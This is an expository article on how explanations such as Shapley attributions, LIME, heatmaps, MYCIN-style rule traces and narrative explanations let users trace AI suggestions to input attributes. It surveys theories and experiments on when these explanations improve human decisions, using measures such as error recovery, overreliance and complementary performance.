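# Theories of how explanations let users trace AI suggestions to input attributes, and when this improves judgement

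## What it means to trace an AI suggestion to its inputs

In AI-assisted decision making, a computer system offers an answer, prediction or recommendation about a case, and a person makes the final decision. A loan officer may see a predicted chance of repayment, a radiologist may see a proposed diagnosis, and a judge may see an estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Many of these systems are too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output. Explainable AI is a research field that develops ways to show users part of how a system reached a particular suggestion. One common way is to show which facts about the case affected the suggestion, and by how much. This lets the user trace the suggestion, which means following it back to the facts that produced it.

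Researchers disagree about whether tracing helps people make better decisions. One view, which goes back at least to the expert systems of the 1970s, is that users who see the grounds for a suggestion can compare them with their own knowledge of the case and catch the system's mistakes. Other views are that people check a suggestion only when checking is worth the effort, or that an explanation mainly gives them a reason to agree. Researchers can use experiments to choose between these views only if they define what a trace contains and what counts as a better decision.

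### A loan score with two attributes

Suppose a bank's system scores loan applicants from 0 to 100 using two facts, called input attributes: whether the applicant has a good income and whether she has a steady job. One applicant has both and scores 80. To find out what each attribute contributed, an analyst can run the system again with one or both withheld. Say the score is 20 with neither attribute, 50 with only the good income and 30 with only the steady job.

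How much of the rise from 20 to 80 comes from income depends on the order in which the attributes enter. If income enters first, it adds 30 points (20 to 50) and the job then adds another 30 (50 to 80). If the job enters first, it adds only 10 (20 to 30) and income then adds 50 (30 to 80). The Shapley method, which comes from game theory on how to divide a joint payoff among players, averages over all orders. Income gets (30 + 50) / 2 = 40 points and the job gets (30 + 10) / 2 = 20, which together equal the 60-point rise. An attribution is a number of this kind, which measures how far one attribute pushed the suggestion up or down.

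Entering first, income adds 30 points and the job adds 10, which makes 40. The other 20 points appear only when the system has both facts, and the Shapley method splits them equally. Nothing about the applicant dictates an equal split. The case for it is mathematical, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, set it out for machine learning. They considered all methods that explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number per attribute, and showed that only the Shapley values meet three conditions:

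- the numbers add up to the system's actual output;
- an attribute that is absent gets zero;
- if the system changes so that an attribute contributes more, or the same, whatever the other attributes are, its attribution does not fall.

For n attributes the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where φᵢ is the attribution of attribute i, f is the system's output and the sum runs over every set S of the other attributes. The bracket is the change in output when i joins the set S. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two attributes both fractions equal one half, which gives the simple average above.

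Most systems cannot run with an attribute missing, so "withholding" one means substituting something for it. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, uses the system's expected output given only the attributes that remain. The 20 in the loan example is then the average score when no attributes are known, and the attributions account for the difference between that average and 80. The same applicant would get different attributions if the starting point were, for example, the average score among applicants the bank has already accepted. Exact calculation also becomes impractical as attributes are added, because each one doubles the number of combinations. Ten attributes require 1,024 combinations and thirty require more than a billion, so practical tools estimate the values. LIME, an older and equally well-known method, instead varies the input around the case at hand, measures how the output changes,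 and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights then serve as attributions.

### What the numbers state

An attribution describes how one system behaved on one case. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), in *Expl(AI)ned*, contrast it with the weights in an ordinary statistical regression, which describe how an attribute relates to an outcome across a whole data set. An attribution can differ between applicants because the effect of a good income on the score depends on the rest of the file. A loan officer who sees income count for 40 points in one case has not learned a general rule about how income affects scores, even within the same system.

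The loan officer also hasn't learned what makes people repay. The system may give weight to a steady job because people with steady jobs in its training data also tended to have savings, and it was the savings that helped them repay. Bauer and colleagues imagine an officer who sees that the system expects an applicant to default mainly because of his age and gender. She learns that these attributes drove the prediction, but not whether age has any bearing on this man's ability to pay, or whether a bank may lawfully or decently use it. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments with human participants, points out that people have trouble telling valid patterns from spurious ones when a system finds patterns they would not have noticed.

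Attributions also don't show whether the suggestion is right. Lundberg and Lee call the first of their conditions "local accuracy", but it only requires the attributions to match the system's output. An absurd score of 80 can be broken down into 20 + 40 + 20 just as a sensible one can. To spot a mistake from the trace, the user needs other knowledge, such as that the "steady job" ended last week. Tracing also assumes that the displayed numbers reflect what the system computed. This property is called faithfulness, and estimated attributions may lack it.

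### Other forms of explanation

Feature attributions are very popular, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists several alternatives. Experiments on explanation have used most of them. Lai and colleagues sort the forms of explanation by what the user sees.

An example-based explanation shows similar past cases and their outcomes. A predicted house price, for instance, comes with the actual sale prices of comparable homes. The user has to work out which attributes make the cases alike. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the suggestion, for example that the applicant would have got the loan with $10,000 more income. This also traces the suggestion to an attribute, but it differs from an attribution, because the applicant can't tell from the 40 points for income in the example above how much more she must earn.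 A rule-based explanation gives an if-then condition that the case satisfied.

For images, where the inputs are thousands of pixels, the usual display is a heatmap. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) made heatmaps for a set of visual puzzles. A program covered a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, recorded how much the system's score for its chosen answer changed, moved the patch by 10 pixels and repeated this over the whole image. It then added up the changes and used the totals to colour the picture. Because the program recorded only the size of each change, a bright region could have counted for the answer or against it. Viewers can see from such a heatmap which parts of the image mattered, but they have to work out for themselves what those parts mean.

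The most recent form to spread widely is the narrative explanation, a reason written in ordinary prose, now usually by a language model. In the same puzzle study, the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for its best choice and three or four lines of logic behind it. A narrative may name input attributes and even rank them, but nothing in the procedure links the prose to a calculation like the one for the loan. A narrative can also argue that the answer is right without explaining how the system reached it. That argument may be more useful than a trace to a user who wants to check the answer.

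### How to tell whether judgement has improved

The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right. A single accuracy figure hides how people reached it, however, and with a little algebra one can take it apart. Let the system's suggestion be right with probability p. When it is right, the user decides correctly by following it, and the share of correct suggestions that she follows is her *agreement with correct suggestions*. When it is wrong, she decides correctly only by rejecting it and finding the right answer, and the share of wrong suggestions with which she manages this is her *error recovery*. If each case has one right answer, then

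final accuracy = p × agreement with correct suggestions + (1 − p) × error recovery

Cohen and colleagues define the two shares this way, and we can check the formula against their figures. In an experiment with law-school admission questions, the researchers fixed the system's accuracy at 60%. Participants in one group followed 89.2% of the correct suggestions and recovered from 47.5% of the wrong ones. The formula gives 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5%, which matches the reported accuracy.

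In an invented case, a system is right 70% of the time. Without explanations, users follow 80% of its correct suggestions and recover from 40% of its errors, so their accuracy is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68%. With explanations, they follow 90% of its correct suggestions but recover from only 15% of its errors. Their accuracy is then 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 15 = 67.5%, almost unchanged. But if each decision is a yes or no, users now follow the system in 88.5% of cases, up from 74%. An observer who measured only how often users took the advice might conclude that the explanations had worked.

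The same shift in behaviour can help or harm, depending on how good the system is:

| System is right | Accuracy before (80% agreement, 40% recovery) | Accuracy after (90% agreement, 15% recovery) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| 70% of the time | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| 90% of the time | 76.0% | 82.5% |

When a system is nearly always right, anything that makes people follow its suggestions more often will raise accuracy, whether or not they understand the explanation. An experiment that reports only a gain in accuracy therefore cannot show that users analysed the case; it also has to examine error recovery.

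Experiments show that one of the two shares can rise without the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples were more likely than those who saw attributions alone to switch from their own wrong answer to the system's correct one. But they were less likely than participants who saw no explanation to keep a correct answer when the system's advice was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding prose explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But when the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper rightly warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from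 bad.

How often people follow a system is an even poorer guide. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which a system is right in two of three cases and a user follows it in two of the three. Her accuracy is 100% if she rejects and corrects the wrong suggestion, but 33.3% if she rejects one of the right ones.

### Overreliance and complementary performance

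Overreliance is following wrong suggestions. In a yes-or-no decision, its rate is 100% minus error recovery. With more options, the two rates can add up to less than 100%, because a user can reject a wrong suggestion and then pick another wrong answer.

The final decision alone also doesn't show what effect the suggestion had, because a user who agrees with a correct suggestion may already have had that answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, in 20 of which participants first answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could revise their answer. The first answer, the suggestion and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns, and the user has told good advice from bad in only some of them.

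Overreliance is a contested measure for another reason. If a user is right 60% of the time and a system is right 90% of the time, and she can't tell in any given case which of them is mistaken, she does best by always following the system. Yet under the usual definition, which counts the wrong suggestions a user follows, she would be overrelying in one case out of ten. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition on such grounds. They separate how often a person sides with the system when the two disagree from how well she chooses when to do so, and they call it overreliance only when she sides with the system more often than a perfectly rational user with the same information would. The usual definition is still useful for describing what happened, but it doesn't show that the user was careless.

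Complementary performance, where a person and a system together decide better than either would alone, is a more ambitious standard than fewer errors. By the accuracy formula, the pair beats the system only if the user corrects errors more often than she rejects correct suggestions. In the invented example without explanations, users corrected errors in 12% of all cases (0.3 × 40) and rejected correct suggestions in 14% (0.7 × 20), so their accuracy was two points below the system's own 70%. With explanations, the figures were 4.5% and 7%, so their accuracy was 2.5 points below.

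Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general condition for complementary performance, in which a person using a system is more accurate than either alone. When the system is more accurate than the person and she never changes an answer they share, they achieve complementary performance if and only if her overrides are right more often than wrong. If she sometimes changes shared answers, the condition is still sufficient as long as those changes hurt accuracy no more often than they help. In a study of knee scans that they reanalysed, radiologists who kept their own reading when the system disagreed were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. The radiologists alone were right in 76% of cases, the system was right in 80%, and the final decisions were right in 77%. Three of the seven clinical studies they examined achieved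 complementary performance.

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) describes several limits of the standard. It is relative, so a poor doctor and a poor system can meet it by performing slightly less poorly together. It requires the true answers, which arrive only after the decisions, so it cannot guide the case at hand. It also does not account for the time and effort the improvement required.

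### Why trust and confidence are not enough

Asking users for their impressions is much easier than scoring their decisions, and many studies of explanation ask whether users trust the system, feel confident or believe they understand it. These questions are reasonable, but the answers are poor measures of judgement, because a feeling that rises equally for right and wrong suggestions doesn't help the user decide which to reject.

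Cohen and colleagues found that explanations raised students' confidence but not their measured accuracy. The 27 students answered visual puzzles unaided, then after seeing the system's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, rating their confidence from 1 to 5 each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the system's answer and was roughly unchanged, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Confidence barely moved with the system's answer (3.66 to 3.61), then rose to 3.81 with the explanation. The study is small, so its null result for accuracy deserves some caution.

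An earlier experiment found that people may prefer the explanation that helps them less. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), participants judged the fat content of meals from photographs with help from a simulated AI. Some explanations listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and others showed similar meals. Participants trusted the ingredient lists more, and most preferred the AI that gave them. But when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the similar meals. Both kinds of explanation made participants feel they better understood how the AI had reached its recommendation.

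In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in the system and more willingness to rely on it also followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Following advice more often raises accuracy only to the extent that the advice is good. Participants who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the system less, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. Ratings sometimes match results, as in the law-school experiment, where the explanations that people rated highest also accompanied the best decisions, but this can be learned only by scoring the decisions. Such scores are still scarce for narrative explanations. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), most evaluations with human decision-makers still focus on trust and reliance.

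## The information-processing view: a trace directs limited attention

The main argument for tracing is that people have limited attention, and a trace helps them direct it to where the suggestion is most open to question, so they catch more of the system's mistakes. For example, a loan officer with ten minutes to review a thick file can't check everything, but if she can see which attributes produced the applicant's score, she can check those.

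### Limited attention, fast thinking and mental models

Economic theory in the 1950s assumed that people work out the consequences of every option and pick the best. Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, objected that this takes more calculation than people can do. He proposed instead that people reason sensibly within limits on their knowledge, computing ability and time, which he called bounded rationality. They go through the options until they find one that is good enough. In 1971 he added that information uses up the attention of those who receive it, so attention becomes scarcer as information becomes more plentiful.

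Psychologists of the same period began to describe a person as a processor of information who takes in signals, holds a few of them in working memory, compares them with what she already knows and chooses a response. Working memory limits this process. George Miller estimated in 1956 that it holds about seven items, and later estimates are nearer four. An officer with thirty facts has to consider them a few at a time, and if she runs out of time, the order in which she takes them determines which ones she never considers.

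Dual-process theory distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking, which relies on first impressions and associations and takes almost no effort, from slow, analytical thinking, which goes step by step and is tiring. An officer who has seen a hundred reasonable scores will probably accept the next one intuitively. A trace might make her slow down if it shows an attribute that looks out of place.

What looks out of place to the loan officer depends on her mental model, a working picture of how something behaves that lets her predict what would happen if one part changed. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the explainable AI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, treats mental models as central to explanation. It also describes them as partial. People tend to oversimplify complex systems, overestimate how well they understand them, and fend off correction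 with arguments that the review calls "knowledge shields". The loan officer has one mental model of borrowers and another of the scoring system. With a bare score, as Bauer and colleagues point out, she can compare only her conclusion with the system's, whereas a trace lets her compare the reasoning as well.

### Five steps from the trace to the decision

Together, these ideas predict a chain of events. In the loan example, the applicant's score of 80 includes 40 points for a good income and 20 for a steady job. Suppose that job ended last week.

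1. The officer sees which attributes mattered. For this she has to look at the explanation and be able to read it, and the displayed numbers have to be faithful to what the system computed.
2. She compares the displayed weights with her own. She needs some view of what should count in a case like this, which a beginner may not have.
3. She notices a mismatch. The system's mistake has to leave a visible mark on the trace, and she has to know something that makes the mark look odd. Here, she has to have heard about the job.
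4. She looks again at the case. She needs time, access to the file and enough motivation to open it.
5. She keeps or rejects the suggestion. The second look has to turn up something that separates a wrong score from a right one, and she needs the authority to overrule the system and a better answer to put in place of its own.

The third step is harder than it looks. For a system that simply adds up weighted attributes, and where the attributes vary independently of one another, the Shapley attribution of attribute i reduces to

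φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

where wᵢ is the system's weight for the attribute, xᵢ the value in the file and x̄ᵢ the average value. An attribute recorded at its average therefore gets zero, however heavily the system weights it. Suppose a clerk has entered an average amount of debt for a man who owes five times as much. The attribution for debt is zero. An officer who starts with the largest numbers will look at debt last, although the debt is exactly what makes the score wrong. The ended job is an easier case, because the error itself produced a large number. A fact that the system never received, such as a pending lawsuit, doesn't appear in the trace at all, and she can only notice its absence.

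The chain is also long. If an officer completes each step 80% of the time, given that she completed the one before, she completes all five for 0.8⁵, or 33%, of wrong suggestions. At 90% per step, the figure is 59%. If an experiment finds no gain in accuracy, the chain may have failed at only one step, and researchers can't tell which one from the final decisions alone.

Correct suggestions can set off the same chain. The officer may notice a mismatch because her own weights are mistaken, and go on to reject a good score. By the accuracy formula, an explanation raises accuracy only if

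(1 − p) × gain in error recovery > p × loss in agreement with correct suggestions

If a system is right 70% of the time, error recovery has to rise by more than 2.3 percentage points for every point of agreement lost, and if it is right 90% of the time, by more than nine. The second look at the case is supposed to keep the loss small, since an officer who rereads the file and finds everything in order has good reason to accept the score. The information-processing view therefore predicts that error recovery rises while agreement with correct suggestions stays about the same.

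### MYCIN's "why" and "how"

The idea that users could correct a computer by following its reasoning is older than most of the theory researchers now cite for it. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program to advise doctors on bacterial infections. It was an expert system, which means it applied if-then rules supplied by specialists. Each rule had a number for how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion. MYCIN asked the doctor questions one at a time, and the doctor could respond to any of them by typing WHY.

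Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation in which a program asked a doctor whether her patient had caught an infection in hospital. When she typed WHY, the program replied that the answer would help to determine the organism's category, and printed the rule it was trying to apply. It had already established three of the rule's conditions: the organism was gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, the rule gave "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that the organism belonged to the enterobacteriaceae, a large family of gut bacteria. A second WHY brought up the program's larger goal, which was to identify the organism. The doctor could also type HOW to see the basis for a condition the program had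 already established. For the point about oxygen, the program cited another rule. For the gram-negative stain, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question she had answered.

That last reply takes the trace back to an input that the doctor can check. If she had mistyped the stain, she would have found out here. MYCIN could do this because it recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried, and its explanations were English translations of those rules. This left little of the gap between explanation and computation that worries users of estimated attributions.

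MYCIN's explanation feature began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in programming code. The team then realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. A 1973 essay by Gorry, who worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT, gave them a stronger reason to show the program's reasoning. He wanted programs to show the facts and steps behind a deduction so that experts helping to improve the program could correct any that were wrong. The MYCIN team extended this argument to doctors who would only consult the program.

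In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 doctors to rate 15 possible demands on a medical advice system from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions came first, at 1.42, while never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45 and never making an error in treatment −0.25. The doctors presumably expected to do some checking themselves, since they would tolerate mistakes but insisted on explanations. However, the survey recorded only what doctors wanted, and 46% of them had no experience with computers. More than half had signed up for a course on medical computing, so the respondents were probably keener on the subject than most doctors.

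Use of the early systems exposed a weakness in the trace. A doctor who typed WHY saw a rule's conditions and conclusion, but not why the conditions led to the conclusion. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, William Clancey's analysis of MYCIN, describes its explanations as made up entirely of rules and goals, because the program did not contain the medical reasoning behind the rules. A specialist could supply that reasoning from memory, but anyone else had nothing to compare the rule with and stopped at the second step of the chain. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) responded with a prototype that reasoned from cause to effect and adjusted its explanations to what the user already knew. Gilbert (1989) wrote in *Explanation and Dialogue* that edited traces of a system's proof helped people to debug it but had limited value for most users.

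### Experiments that measured acceptance

For decades, developers built explanation features with little evidence about their effects and little theory behind them. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support*, selected 217 studies from their 2016 search and classed 101 as proposals for a new technique, 89 as descriptions of a tool and 22 as evaluations. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, complained that everyone since MYCIN had taken the need for explanations for granted without a theoretical basis for why users would use them.

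In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had twenty practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated auditing expert system with three kinds of explanation. A trace explanation lays out the steps that led to the conclusion, a justification gives the rationale behind them, and a strategy explanation describes the system's overall plan for solving the problem. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications did the most to change their minds.

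This result is often cited in favour of explanations, and it does show that professionals respond to reasons. It is much weaker evidence about judgement, because the study measured changes in the auditors' belief in the system's conclusions, whether or not those conclusions were right. Ye and Johnson describe auditing as a field where nobody can readily verify whether a decision is correct. Twenty participants is also a small sample for ranking three kinds of explanation. If the ranking holds, it counts slightly against the idea of tracing, because the trace was not the kind of explanation that changed the auditors' beliefs most.

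In *Explanations from Intelligent Systems* (1999), Gregor and Benbasat brought together scattered findings, mostly from expert systems and similar systems, and related them to theories of cognitive effort and learning and to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. They concluded that explanations matter to users who perceive an anomaly, want to learn, or lack specific knowledge they need to participate in solving the problem.

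In Gregor and Benbasat's account, the user opens the explanation because she has noticed an anomaly, whereas in the five-step chain she notices a mismatch by reading the explanation. The difference matters for wrong suggestions that look plausible, such as the score of 80 for the applicant whose job has ended. Nothing about that score would prompt an officer to ask for reasons, so an explanation shown only on request will not help her.

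Their advice on effort fits this worry. They found that people don't use explanations that take "too much" effort to get, and recommended showing them automatically where this is not intrusive, or else behind a link, and making them specific to the case. The effort need not be large. A dissertation, *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Variations in Expert System Explanation*, compared optional with automatic explanations and concluded that even a single keystroke may affect whether a user looks. (Whether skipping the explanation is a sensible saving of effort is a separate matter, which the cost-benefit view takes up.)

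Toulmin's model helps to explain what the bare traces lacked. He broke everyday arguments into parts, four of which matter here. The claim is what the speaker wants others to accept, in this case that the loan applicant will repay. The data are the facts offered for the claim, here her income and her job. The warrant is the general rule that connects the data to the claim, which might be that people with steady jobs usually keep up their payments. The backing is the evidence for that rule, which would be the bank's records of past loans. MYCIN's trace supplied data and a warrant but no backing. A modern attribution supplies only the data and a number for each item, so the officer has to guess the warrant.

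Gregor and Benbasat proposed that explanations with adequate justification in Toulmin's sense would be more persuasive and lead to more trust, agreement and acceptance. A stated warrant could help an officer check a score, for instance by reminding her that this applicant's work is seasonal. But the predicted outcome is again agreement, which rises just as much when the warrant merely sounds good. Their review also concludes that well-designed explanations have improved performance and learning, which is closer to the evidence needed to support the information-processing view.

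Researchers had good reason to measure acceptance, because they saw people ignoring good advice. *The Effects of Structural Characteristics of Explanations on Use of a DSS* (Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence, 2006) cites experiments in which students kept overriding a forecasting or planning system even when they could see it outperforming them and could earn money for accuracy. When users like these have a good system, accepting more of its advice improves their accuracy.

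Their own experiment shows the limits of the measure. They gave 116 business students in Turkey 30 graphs of past data, each with a forecast for the next period, a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, and an explanation. The explanations were long or short, and confident or hesitant in tone. The students then made their own final forecasts, and the researchers measured acceptance by how close these were to the system's. Long and confident explanations increased acceptance of the ranges. A longer explanation may contain more to think about, but a confident tone adds no fact about the data that a student could check. At least some of the acceptance therefore came from something other than the analysis that the five-step chain describes.

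### From rules to attributions

Later machine-learning systems, such as neural networks, have no rule about hospital infections to print when a doctor types WHY. LIME, in 2016, and SHAP, a year later, offered attributions as a substitute that works for almost any system. Bauer and colleagues see the two methods as closely related to the "why" and "why not" explanations that Gregor and Benbasat had described for expert systems.

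A small test by LIME's inventors, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, illustrates the information-processing view well. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and twelve mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of the images had produced the predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

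Here people saw what had mattered, compared it with what ought to matter and noticed the mismatch, as the first three steps require. The conditions were nearly ideal. The students knew that snow doesn't make a dog a wolf, they understood how a classifier can go wrong, and the flaw was the same in every picture. They also judged the classifier as a whole. Deciding the species of a single doubtful animal would have been closer to the loan officer's task. The original SHAP paper only compared the method's numbers with the credit that people assigned in simple made-up cases, and did not test anyone's decisions.

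DARPA's explainable AI programme, a large research effort that ran from 2017 to 2021, centred on the psychological theory. Its working assumption was that a good explanation improves the user's mental model of the system, and that a better mental model leads to better performance and to trust that matches the system's real abilities. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* accordingly asks whether people understand more after receiving an explanation. It stresses that people learn how something works by asking what would happen if a fact were different, or why the answer was X when they expected Y. An officer who could ask the scoring system what score it would give an applicant without a job would learn the ended job's effect without having to infer it from a bar on a chart.

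### Recent versions of the theory

*Explicating the Trust Process for Effective Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, is the newest full statement of this view. It separates the cues a system displays from what the user perceives in them, and divides transparency into three stages. Explainability is the output itself, such as a set of weights. Interpretability is the user's mental processing of that output, and understanding is the mental model she forms from it. This model shapes her attitudes to the system, which in turn shape her decision to rely on it. According to the paper, trust is likely to match the system's quality only if the display contains the right amount of information, all of it perceptible and true. This is roughly the condition on the first step of the chain.

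The paper's main addition is that users bring existing beliefs about machines. Some people tend to trust machines in general, and some also hold a "perfect automation schema", which combines high expectations of machines with the feeling that one should abandon a machine once it errs. The paper proposes that such beliefs, along with personality and background, shape a user's first impressions, and that beliefs about machines in general lose influence as she learns about the particular system. These beliefs could disrupt the chain at both ends. An officer who assumes the score is right may never compare its weights with her own, and one who can't forgive an error may catch a single bad score and then reject the next ten good ones. These are hypotheses, and the paper reports no new experiment. Its account also ends with trust and reliance, so its implications for accuracy still need to be worked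 out.

In *On the Influence of Cognitive Styles on Users' Understanding of Explanations*, Riefle, Benz and colleagues (2022) asked whether everyone processes a trace in the same way. They treated the two ways of thinking in dual-process theory as lasting habits that differ between people. Someone with a rational style gathers information and weighs it systematically, while someone with an intuitive style relies on experience and first impressions. The researchers predicted that rational thinkers would better understand rules and attributions, which reward step-by-step reasoning, and that intuitive thinkers would better understand examples. In a web experiment, they measured how well people thought they understood the explanations and how well they answered questions with checkable answers. The early results showed substantial differences in understanding between the styles.

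If the prediction about attributions is right, it is a problem for the information-processing view, because a table of weights would be most useful to people already inclined to analyse the case and least useful to the fast, intuitive deciders it was supposed to slow down. An example of a similar applicant who lost her job and defaulted might help them more.

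## The rational-choice view: an explanation is worth what it adds to the decision

The information-processing view is based on people's limits, such as being unable to keep thirty facts in mind at once. Under the rational-choice view, researchers imagine a user without these limits and ask how much better she would decide with an explanation than without one. The usual kinds of explanation would not improve her decisions at all. If they help real users, they must make up for something those users lack, and researchers can then ask what that is and how much there is to gain.

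### What a signal is worth

Decision theory describes a choice by the actions available, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a utility for every combination of action and state. A signal is anything the decision-maker observes before she acts. Its value of information is the expected utility of the best action with the signal, minus that of the best action without it:

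value of V = R(V) − R(∅)

R(∅) = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | V] ]

Here a is an action, s the state and u the utility. The decision-maker has to pick one action for all cases unless she sees the signal, which lets her pick a different action for each value she might observe. This is why the maximum is then taken inside the average.

An explanation that never changes the user's best action is worth nothing, however much it changes what they believe. Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give the example of a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. The utility is 0 if she does the biopsy and the patient has the disease, −100 if she does it on a healthy patient, and −10 if she doesn't do one. She should therefore do the biopsy only if the disease is more than 90% likely. An explanation that moves her estimate from 40% to 80% may feel very informative,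 but her best decision is still not to do the biopsy.

A loan example shows how the calculation works. A bank earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $2,000 on one that isn't. Applicants may or may not have a good income and may or may not have a steady job, and the four combinations are equally common. The bank's system suggests lending to anyone with a good income or a steady job. The system gives income more weight, so its explanation names income as the main reason whenever the applicant's income is good.

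| Applicant has | Chance of repaying | Expected profit if the bank lends | Suggestion | Main reason shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good income and steady job | 90% | $700 | Lend | Income |
| Good income only | 80% | $400 | Lend | Income |
| Steady job only | 50% | −$500 | Lend | Job |
| Neither | 20% | −$1,400 | Refuse | None |

The system is wrong about the third kind of applicant. An ideal loan officer, who knows all the figures in the table, would do as well as possible with whatever she can see:

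| The officer sees | She lends to | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | $0 |
| The suggestion | Everyone the system approves | $150 |
| The suggestion and the explanation | Those approved because of income | $275 |
| Both attributes | Everyone with a good income | $275 |
| Both attributes, the suggestion and the explanation | Everyone with a good income | $275 |

If she sees only the suggestion, the explanation is worth another $125 per applicant. As the tracing theory describes, she gains this by rejecting suggestions that rest on a steady job alone, which she knows is a poor basis for a loan. If she already has both attributes in front of her, neither the explanation nor the suggestion is worth anything.

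### Why the ideal user gains nothing

The zero follows from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951, so it does not depend on these particular numbers. A garbling of a signal is a second signal that someone could produce from the first without more information about the state of the world, by summarising it, dropping part of it or adding noise. According to Blackwell's theorem, signal B is a garbling of signal A exactly when every decision-maker who maximises expected utility does at least as well with A as with B, whatever decision she faces. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) gives the intuition that a garbling adds noise to the original signal and so cannot raise expected utility.

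Suppose a clerk copies the loan files and enters income wrongly for one applicant in five. The copies are a garbling of the originals. An officer can earn at most $125 per applicant from the copies, compared with $275 from the originals, even if she allows for the clerk's error rate.

Hullman and colleagues apply the theorem to explanations. Let X be the input attributes, Ŷ the system's suggestion and Z the explanation, and let some procedure compute Z from X and Ŷ. Anyone who has X and Ŷ can produce Z by running the procedure, so the three together are a garbling of the first two. Anyone who has all three can throw Z away, so the first two are also a garbling of the three. By Blackwell's theorem, neither set can be worth more than the other:

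R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

This proof covers attributions, heatmaps and counterfactuals. It also covers a narrative explanation if a language model writes it from the file and the suggestion alone. If the model had also looked up the applicant's employer and found that the firm had closed, the proof would not apply, because the narrative would contain a new fact about the case.

The suggestion is itself a garbling of the attributes, so, as Hullman and colleagues point out, a rational user who already has the attributes gains nothing from the system's prediction either. The theorem is therefore a poor argument against explanations in particular, since by the same reasoning nobody would need the AI. It is useful because it shows that anyone who expects an attribution to improve decisions must assume that users fall short of the rational ideal in some way the attribution can correct. Hullman and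 colleagues ask researchers to specify that shortfall before they run an experiment.

### Three ways in which real users fall short

The ideal user sees every input, knows how the inputs relate to outcomes, and computes without limit. Explanations can gain value when any of these assumptions fails.

An explanation's value can depend on which attribute the user overlooks. A loan officer in a hurry might read an applicant's job but skip the income. With the job and the AI's suggestion, she can earn at most $150 per applicant. The explanation raises this to $275 because she can infer that the applicant's income is good if the explanation is "income" and that it isn't if the explanation is "job". If she had read the income and skipped the job, she would have earned $275 even without the explanation.

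People do overlook useful attributes. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, analysed judgements that 5,524 people had made about whether videos were deepfakes, with and without help from an AI. One sign of a fake was a flickering face. Information about flicker would have improved the people's decisions more than the AI's predictions, so people were making less use of it than they could. An explanation that pointed to the flicker might have helped them, although the analysis did not test one.

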